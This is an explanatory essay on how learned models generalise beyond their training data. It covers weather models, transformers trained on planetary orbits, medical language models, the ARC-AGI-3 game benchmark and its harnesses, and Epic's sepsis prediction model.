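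Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts for 2022 from two such models, WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They scored each forecast by the squared error of its probability that a heat record would occur. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 did 24% better than the physics-based ensemble and GenCast did 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The two learned models also did better when the researchers checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but the results against ERA5 were mixed.

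Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat that exceeded previous records by increasing margins. In forecasts made two days ahead, these ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one at the old record, and 55–62% better at a threshold two standard deviations beyond it. The standard deviation here measures how much a month's highest temperature varies from year to year. These scores are limited evidence that the learned models extrapolate well, because only 28 cases passed the higher threshold and the gain came mostly from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. The learned models also did better on cold records in most comparisons, but their results for wind were mixed.

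The later studies therefore weaken the claim that learned models can't forecast beyond their training data, but they don't show that the models have no such limit. Changing the training data would test the claim more directly. Zhang and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which FourCastNet, an earlier learned model, predicted tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them.

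### What a network learns from planetary orbits

It is hard to tell what a weather model has learned, because nobody has a short, exact description of the weather to compare it with. Planetary orbits are easier. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and the tides. The force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

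$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

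Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and used a program to find the formula that best fit its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they repeated the exercise with a learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

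A failure on one new task might be a peculiarity of that task, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive-bias probe. It tests whether a network generalises from small amounts of data in the way that a particular theory would suggest. The probe has five steps:

1. Choose a theory and write down the state it assigns to each input. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
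2. Create many small datasets in which the right answers depend only on the state. For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets, each based on a different linear function of the state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network further on each dataset, and record its predictions for inputs outside that dataset.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the copies' predictions are across all the datasets.
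5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a learner that receives the true state, and compare the results.

For the orbits, the similarity of two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ was

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D} \big(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2$$

where m̂_D is the copy trained on dataset D. The value is zero if every copy gives the two inputs the same answer, and falls further below zero as the answers move apart. Many functions fit each small dataset, so there is no single right prediction for a new input. But copies that rely on the state should give similar answers for two orbits in nearly the same state, whatever the task. The orbit network did poorly on this test. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

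Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They trained networks on records of games until about 90% or more of the networks' moves were legal. They then gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the networks further on a few examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating sequences alike when they led to the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer not trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the transformer rely more on the board.

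Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggested why. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, the boards it produced were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the complete board, just as predicting positions along an ellipse doesn't require knowing the force, so a network can do very well on held-out tests of either task without learning these things.

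### Training choices that favour Newton's law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit network's failure to how Vafa and colleagues trained it, and tested three changes on simulated orbits around a single sun.

The first concerned how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word in a language model. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, and even after 20 billion symbols of training data it had learned only a blurred map of space. Using fewer bins improved the map, and when the coordinates were entered as ordinary numbers, the network did not need to learn one.

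Using ordinary numbers also let small errors build up as the network used its own predictions as inputs, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a moderate amount of random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. The network then predicted more accurately with ordinary numbers than with bins.

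The network still didn't learn Newton's law. When it could use up to 100 past positions, it behaved more like Kepler. Its internal values encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. The third change was to let it use only the two latest positions, which are enough to calculate the next one if the time step Δt is short:

$$\mathbf r_{t+\Delta t} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-\Delta t} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{\lVert \mathbf r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

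Here **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The last term is the effect of gravity. Liu and colleagues' simulations use GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. With these values, if a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier, the formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

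The network given only two positions encoded the force almost perfectly in its internal values, with an R² of 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network given a longer history. The network with the longer history encoded the dimensions of the ellipse better, with an R² of 0.998 compared with about 0.9. It also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. A developer who chose between the two networks by their prediction error would therefore have chosen the Kepler-like one.

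Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that represents the mechanism will work better in situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation. They did not test their networks on a planet with a second star nearby, for example. Their method shows that the force can be read from the network's internal values, but this doesn't prove that the network uses the force to make predictions. They also limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. A scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose.

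### Gears-level and behavioural models

The rationalist community, a group of writers and readers centred on the website LessWrong, calls a model "gears-level" if it describes the parts of a system and how they interact. A behavioural or black-box model only relates the system's inputs to its outputs. The term comes from a 2017 post by Valentine Smith, *Gears in Understanding*, which uses a box of interlocking gears as an example. Someone who can see how the gears mesh can work out from the first gear's direction which way the last will turn. One of Smith's tests for a gears-level model is whether someone who forgot one part could work it out from the rest.

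The difference matters most when one part of a system changes and the others stay the same. Suppose a star suddenly lost half its mass. By Newton's law, a planet on a circular orbit would then be moving just fast enough to escape. A model that fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions would still predict the old circle. An astronomer who learned of the change could enter the star's new mass into Newton's law, but not into the fitted ellipse, which has no separate term for mass.

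The blood test is a more practical example. Doctors who know that a result is the severity of the infection plus the laboratory's error can calculate the best weight to give results from any laboratory, while the model fitted at the first hospital keeps the weight that suited that hospital. The doctors need to measure the new laboratory's error, which they can do by testing samples of known strength, but they don't need to know what happened to any of the second hospital's patients. Lucas similarly advised economists to model what stays the same under a new policy.

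John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, compared gears-level models to capital investments in a 2019 post. Gears-level models take more work to build than behavioural models, but people can use them for many questions, including ones nobody had in mind at the start. If the question and the environment will stay the same, a behavioural model may be the better choice. For example, GraphCast and FuXi use no equations of motion, yet they forecast ordinary weather better than HRES.

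### Fitted parts in physical models

Physical weather models, like learned ones, are partly fitted to data. Most clouds are much smaller than HRES's 9 km cells, so the model can't calculate them directly from the equations of motion. Instead, it uses parametrisations, which are simplified formulas for the combined effect of small processes on a whole cell. Modellers choose some of the constants in these formulas by comparing the results with observations. A formula tuned to today's clouds could fail in a warmer climate, as a learned model could, because it was fitted to different conditions.

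Forecasting centres also correct the output of physical models with statistics. Wessel and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and used it to adjust the average and the spread at each location. In 2022 this reduced the share of heat records above every forecast from 39–45% to 9–16%, about the same as for the learned models. The raw ensemble had therefore missed many records because of regular errors that could be identified from two years of past forecasts, even though its equations were built to work at any temperature. A drawback of the correction was that, three days ahead, the adjusted ensemble predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred.

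Learned weather models also depend on physics. Their main training data, ERA5, come partly from a physical model, and most start each forecast from an analysis produced partly by another physical model. Some newer systems explicitly combine the two approaches, for example by using equations for large-scale air motion and a neural network for smaller processes. Zhang and colleagues consider such hybrids a promising way to forecast record-breaking weather.

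Even a law with no fitted formulas for small processes has limits. In the 1820s, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law predicted. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each assumed that the law was right and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off that path. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to the position Le Verrier had predicted in 1846. Mercury's orbit also deviated slightly, and some astronomers looked for another unknown planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Newton's law is not quite accurate so close to the sun, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915.

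A physical law is also an approximation, and success in one environment doesn't guarantee success in others. Its advantage is that people can often test its parts separately and ask which ones a new environment would affect. A scientist who wants to use a physical weather model in a warmer climate can expect energy to be conserved there too and concentrate on the formulas for clouds. Scientists have no comparable list of parts to check in GraphCast's weights.

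## Whether general-purpose models escape the trade-off

GraphCast only forecasts the weather, while a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini can explain a blood test, translate a letter and fix a computer program. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of books, websites and code. They then train it on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Users describe their task in a prompt, the text and other material that the model receives as input.

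Information in the prompt can remove part of the trade-off between accuracy in one environment and accuracy in others. In the blood test example, a model with a fixed weight had to compromise between the hospital with the good laboratory (s = 0.25) and the one with the poor laboratory (s = 4). But a model that also receives the laboratory's error variance can use a weight of 0.8 in the first hospital and 0.2 in the second. Its errors are then 0.20 and 0.80, the same as those of a model made for each hospital alone. This requires a more complicated model, more varied training data and one extra measurement.

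### A wider training environment or a better procedure

A general-purpose model may do many tasks well because its training environment was so wide that few uses lie outside it, or because it learned procedures that also work outside it. Developers could build the blood test model either way. They could store the best weight for every laboratory with s between 0.25 and 4 and have the model use the nearest stored weight for any other laboratory, or they could have the model calculate the weight as 1/(1 + s). The table shows the expected squared error of each version.

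| Laboratory's error variance s | In the training data? | Stored weights | Calculated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | No | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 25 | No | 1.64 | 0.96 |

No held-out test at the training hospitals could distinguish the two versions. The formula also gives the wrong weight for a laboratory that reports its results on an inverted scale, and the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a procedure that works everywhere. Both explanations can be true of one model, because a wide training environment may favor learning a procedure. For a million laboratories, one formula can replace a long list of weights.

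If the width of the training environment explains a model's success, its accuracy should fall as tasks become less like the training data, even when people find those tasks no harder. A good test is therefore an unpublished, new kind of task that people can do at first sight. Developers could go further by removing every puzzle of one kind from the training data, retraining the model and measuring how much of its ability to solve them remains. Outsiders can't do this, but they can compare a new model's gains on a famous benchmark with its gains on an obscure one that needs the same skill. If the model gains a lot on the famous benchmark and little on the obscure one, its developers have probably extended the training environment towards the famous one. High accuracy alone doesn't settle the question, because the network that predicted orbits did so without learning Newton's law.

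### Specialised and general models in medicine

If generality still reduces accuracy, specialised models should outperform general-purpose ones on their own tasks. In medicine, two recent studies of OpenEvidence reached opposite conclusions. OpenEvidence is a language model trained on medical literature, and many US doctors use it to look up treatments and drug risks.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that general models did better than clinical tools. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives figures from the version published in *Nature Medicine*. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini answered 97.4% correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, both clinical tools. On open-ended medical conversations,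 GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while OpenEvidence scored 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians.

In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer of the study's first version wrote that its design and inferences had fundamental flaws, but allowed that the basic observation might be right.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 physicians to compare answers to 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence. Each physician saw two answers at a time, on a topic from their own specialty, without knowing which systems had written them. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1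 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

Parts of this design favour OpenEvidence. Its own users asked the questions, the company sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians had an account with it. Feng and colleagues checked for some of these effects, and OpenEvidence still came first, but by a smaller margin. On questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, its accuracy score fell from +24.7 to +14.1, and its lead was also smaller among physicians without an account.

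Answer length also mattered. Every system had a positive accuracy score in comparisons where its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83.4% of the time, so some of its poor result may reflect brevity rather than mistakes.

The conflict between the two studies can't be explained entirely by general models being good at exams and specialised ones at real work, because Vishwanath and colleagues also used real questions. The studies differed in where the questions came from and in how people judged the answers. A doctor's preference between two texts, usually formed in a couple of minutes, is not the same as a correct diagnosis. The journalist Simon Spichak, who reported on the dispute, found a lack of independent evaluations and of data on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

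### What the accuracy costs

*From Small to Large* (2026) compares language models of different sizes on medical questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, answered 86.8% correctly, 1.5 percentage points less than the best model, at a seventh of the price. GPT-5.6 Luna was about one point more accurate than DeepSeek but cost $3.29 per thousand correct answers, compared with $0.32 for DeepSeek. Users can therefore save most of the money without choosing a specialised model.

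*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that is built on a small model and costs $0.0072 per case, compared with $0.0128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.0110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year would save $56 by using it instead of Gemini, a difference the paper calls material. A single extra misdiagnosis would cost far more than that, so accuracy should decide the choice here.

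Price matters more when a company processes millions of short texts, and small specialised models can do very well on such work. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters and extra training on the task scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts. Without such training, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846. Whether specialising appears to win therefore depends on which general model is used for comparison. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that small models with extra training rivalled the leading general ones at identifying relations between people, places and things in a text. The small models ran on an ordinary gaming computer, so users did not have to send their texts to another company.

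According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), no model led on every kind of task in the summer of 2026, partly because developers had aimed at different tasks. This fits Levins's picture of a boundary, since the newest general models beat older ones on almost everything, but the best models at a given time each lead on some tasks and trail on others.

### What fine-tuning gains and loses

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. In the blood test example, suppose a general model uses a fixed weight of 0.5 and developers fine-tune it on records from the hospital with the good laboratory. The weight moves to 0.8, which lowers the error at that hospital from 0.31 to 0.20 but raises it at the hospital with the poor laboratory from 1.25 to 2.60.

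*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) measured the gain from fine-tuning and how much of it carried over to new data. The task was to sort security documents into 51 subcategories and report the result in a fixed format. Fine-tuning raised an openly available model's accuracy on the main categories by 8.7 percentage points and its adherence to the list of subcategories by 29.2 points. The fine-tuned model beat leading general models by 15 to 20 points on the benchmark made for this task, and by 7.4 points on real documents from elsewhere.

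The fine-tuned model therefore kept between a third and a half of its lead, although the two tests may also have differed in difficulty. Much of what it had learned was how to follow the prescribed list and format, which mainly helps offices that use that list.

To find out whether fine-tuning made a model worse at other tasks, researchers have to test the same model on those tasks before and after fine-tuning. They call a drop in these scores catastrophic forgetting. Neither the shrinking lead nor the results of Boglioni and colleagues show whether this happened. Their fine-tuned OPT model did no better than guessing on one new dataset, but it might have done no better there before fine-tuning.

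The loss depends on how developers fine-tune. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A cheaper method called LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation", leaves a matrix of original weights W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training an openly available language model further on programming and mathematics. Full fine-tuning generally improved the model more in the new subject, while LoRA preserved more of the model's earlier performance on other tasks, such as common-sense questions.

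Developers can avoid this loss by keeping the original model and using the fine-tuned copy only for its own task, but then somebody has to recognise which cases belong to that task.

### Unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is designed to test models on tasks unlike anything in their training data. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The games are simple and played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells and watching what changes. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one different from the others and from existing video games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

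The score rewards players who learn quickly. If a player needs a actions to finish a level for which the human standard is h, the level's score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap. Taking twice as many actions as the human standard earns 25%, and later levels count for more than early ones. The foundation stops a model that has used five times the typical human number of actions, so any completed level earns about 4% or more. At the release in March 2026, the best leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on a set of 55 private games. By this arithmetic, it had completed at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted by their importance.

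The record then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions. Under conditions closer to OpenAI's own products, it scored as high as 99.9%, and in one such run it needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels.

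This is hard to explain by memorization alone, because the 55 games were private and the foundation had deliberately made them different from the 25 it published. Astra also behaved as if it were working out rules. It wrote down the positions of objects, what each control did and which steps to take next, in a compact notation it made up for the game. A model that had only stored solutions to known games would have had little use for such notes.

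Still, the models that improved so much came out after the games' format became public, so developers could have generated thousands of similar games and trained their models on them. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks used numbers for colours, and Gemini 3 named the right colours in its reasoning without being told which number stood for which.

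Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, give some support to this suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

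Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result might be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Training on many similar games could teach a model to explore, guess the rules and test the guess, and this procedure would work in games it has never seen. It is still unclear how far beyond such games the procedure works. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key unknown is how robust its new ability is.

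### The model and its harness

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that sends it each new picture, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the model continues from a condensed version, which is called compaction. The table gives scores and total costs on the private games for several levels of reasoning before each move.

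| Amount of reasoning | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher at every setting and cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, but many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored with the adapter. Even that 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

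OpenAI had already shown how much a harness matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company preserved the model's reasoning and used compaction. The official harness at that time discarded the reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but this isn't fair either, because Opus 5's score came from the harder private games.

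OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. A harness that discards this reasoning puts them in an environment unlike the one they were trained in, so the lower score is partly due to distribution shift. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats such choices as part of the environment, so changing a game's description, leaving out the pictures or allowing an extra kind of action creates a different environment even though the game is the same.

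A good enough harness can solve some games for the model. A research team at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game, but on a fifth the model scored 0.0% with and without it. Its designers had included strategies that suited only some games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

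The Provider Adapter is legitimate by this standard, and its results are better evidence of what Astra can do when people use it as OpenAI intended. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same rules. Both scores depend on how the model is run as well as on the model itself, which is consistent with Parker's account of adequacy because that account includes the user's method.

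### Whether open-ended environments rule out general intelligence

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that any such result could lead to general intelligence. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep changing and have no fixed set of possible states. Such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one long history can differ from the average over all possible histories.

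They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the money grows by 5% a round. But a player with as many wins as losses loses about 5% a round, because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting sum, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a percent of the starting sum left.

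Landgrebe and Smith argue that a model's low error on training and test data is informative about future cases only if all of them come from the same distribution. Non-ergodic processes produce new cases from a different distribution, so a low error "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They argue that human behaviour and its environment are always non-ergodic, so nobody can sample them adequately. They conclude that a machine can't acquire the models it would need for artificial general intelligence, which is therefore impossible.

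They also respond to two objections. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They reply, correctly, that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that there is one stable function to find. The second is that a brain is a physical system, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. They reply that this principle is unproven, and that a simulation would need equations and starting values for roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could obtain. This is a good argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but developers of language models aren't trying to do that.

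The argument's weak point is its step from "no guarantee" to "impossible", because a model can succeed without a proof that it will. Newton's law came with no guarantee that it would hold beyond the planets from which he derived it, but astronomers used it to find Neptune. Guarantees are also possible under some changes of distribution. Anchor regression, for example, has one for shifts of limited size.

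Non-ergodicity does not prevent learning either. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and keeps tossing it. The average over both possible draws is 50% heads, but the share of heads in any single sequence of tosses approaches either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. A rule that always predicts heads is right half the time on average. A rule that predicts whichever side came up more often in the first five tosses is right about the next toss 89% of the time. In Peters's gamble, too, anyone can learn the odds from past rounds and decide not to play.

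Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this by saying that such simple examples don't carry over to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. That claim is much stronger than non-ergodicity, and it can't be true without exceptions. They accept that language models have captured most of syntax, and that programmers who check the output carefully can use these models very effectively. Their conclusion also requires that general intelligence depend on patterns no machine could ever learn, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish that.

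They also write that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they regard the brain as entirely physical. So at least one physical system copes with open-ended environments without a representative sample of the future. They reply that nobody can model how it does so. But people built aeroplanes without a complete model of a bird, and a machine might handle new situations in ways its makers don't fully understand. Their argument doesn't rule out such a machine, though that doesn't mean anyone will build one.

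Landgrebe and Smith point out that leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that had leaked into training data, but only about 23% on its harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, when that appeared. The 23% figure was out of date by October 2026, since the best score had reached 80.3% by July. That month, OpenAI also judged about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks to be broken.

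The broken tasks alone don't explain the rise from 23% to 80.3%. Even if the model that scored 80.3% passed every broken task, it must have solved 50.3 of the other 70 tasks in every hundred, or 72%. A model that scored 23% can have solved at most 33% of the sound tasks, and only if it failed every broken one. Leaked solutions could account for some of this difference, so the gain in ability may be smaller than the difference suggests.

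Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks are not evidence that general intelligence is impossible, but they predict that machines will fail on tests that are constantly renewed and contain material absent from their training. ARC-AGI-3's private games come fairly close to such a test, and Astra completed nearly all of them. But the games have fixed rules, so Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably answer that these are not the open-ended environments they had in mind.

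## Deploying a model in a new domain

Hospitals have to decide whether to use learned models before anyone has settled what such models can do in principle. Many have faced this decision with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but symptoms vary between patients, and doctors often recognise the condition late. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to about half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk from their medical record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

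### One hospital's test of the first version

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, after developing and checking it on 405,000 patient encounters. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021) and found an AUC of 0.63.

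The alerts were also often wrong. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis and that the model flagged 18% of patients. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis and the model would flag 180, of whom about 22 had it. Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case, and the model would still have missed two thirds of the cases.

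Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher one. This is a fair point about false alarms, although a higher threshold also misses more cases. But the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the low threshold can't explain the fall to 0.63. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients staff might otherwise have missed. These seem to be the same patients the researchers had counted as 7% of the sepsis cases and cited as evidence that the model added little.

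Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

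The timing matters because the first version also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, and the score jumps at 10:05 because the order is now in the record. The score is correct, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes a later Michigan study that measured this effect. The model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from signs that staff already suspected sepsis, just as an X-ray network can detect a collapsed lung from the tube that treats it. A larger held-out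 test with Epic's original labels would not have exposed the problem.

Results elsewhere were mixed. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a study by MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, and Case Western Reserve University that supported sepsis warnings of this kind. But TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis in which the Epic sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the news site STAT in which the model's performance dropped significantly over time.

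### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. In studies that use hospital records, a patient meets this definition if organ function worsens around the time doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said the definition didn't exist when it developed the first model.

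In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained it on local records. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis patients excluded for lack of an early score |
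|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

This time the outside results were close to the AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. The new version beat the old one at every site and on every measure. But Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, because it needs a threshold of 14 to reach 60%.

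The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the laboratory had returned a blood count. Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage, so Wong and colleagues left these patients out. If a hospital counts them as missed, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

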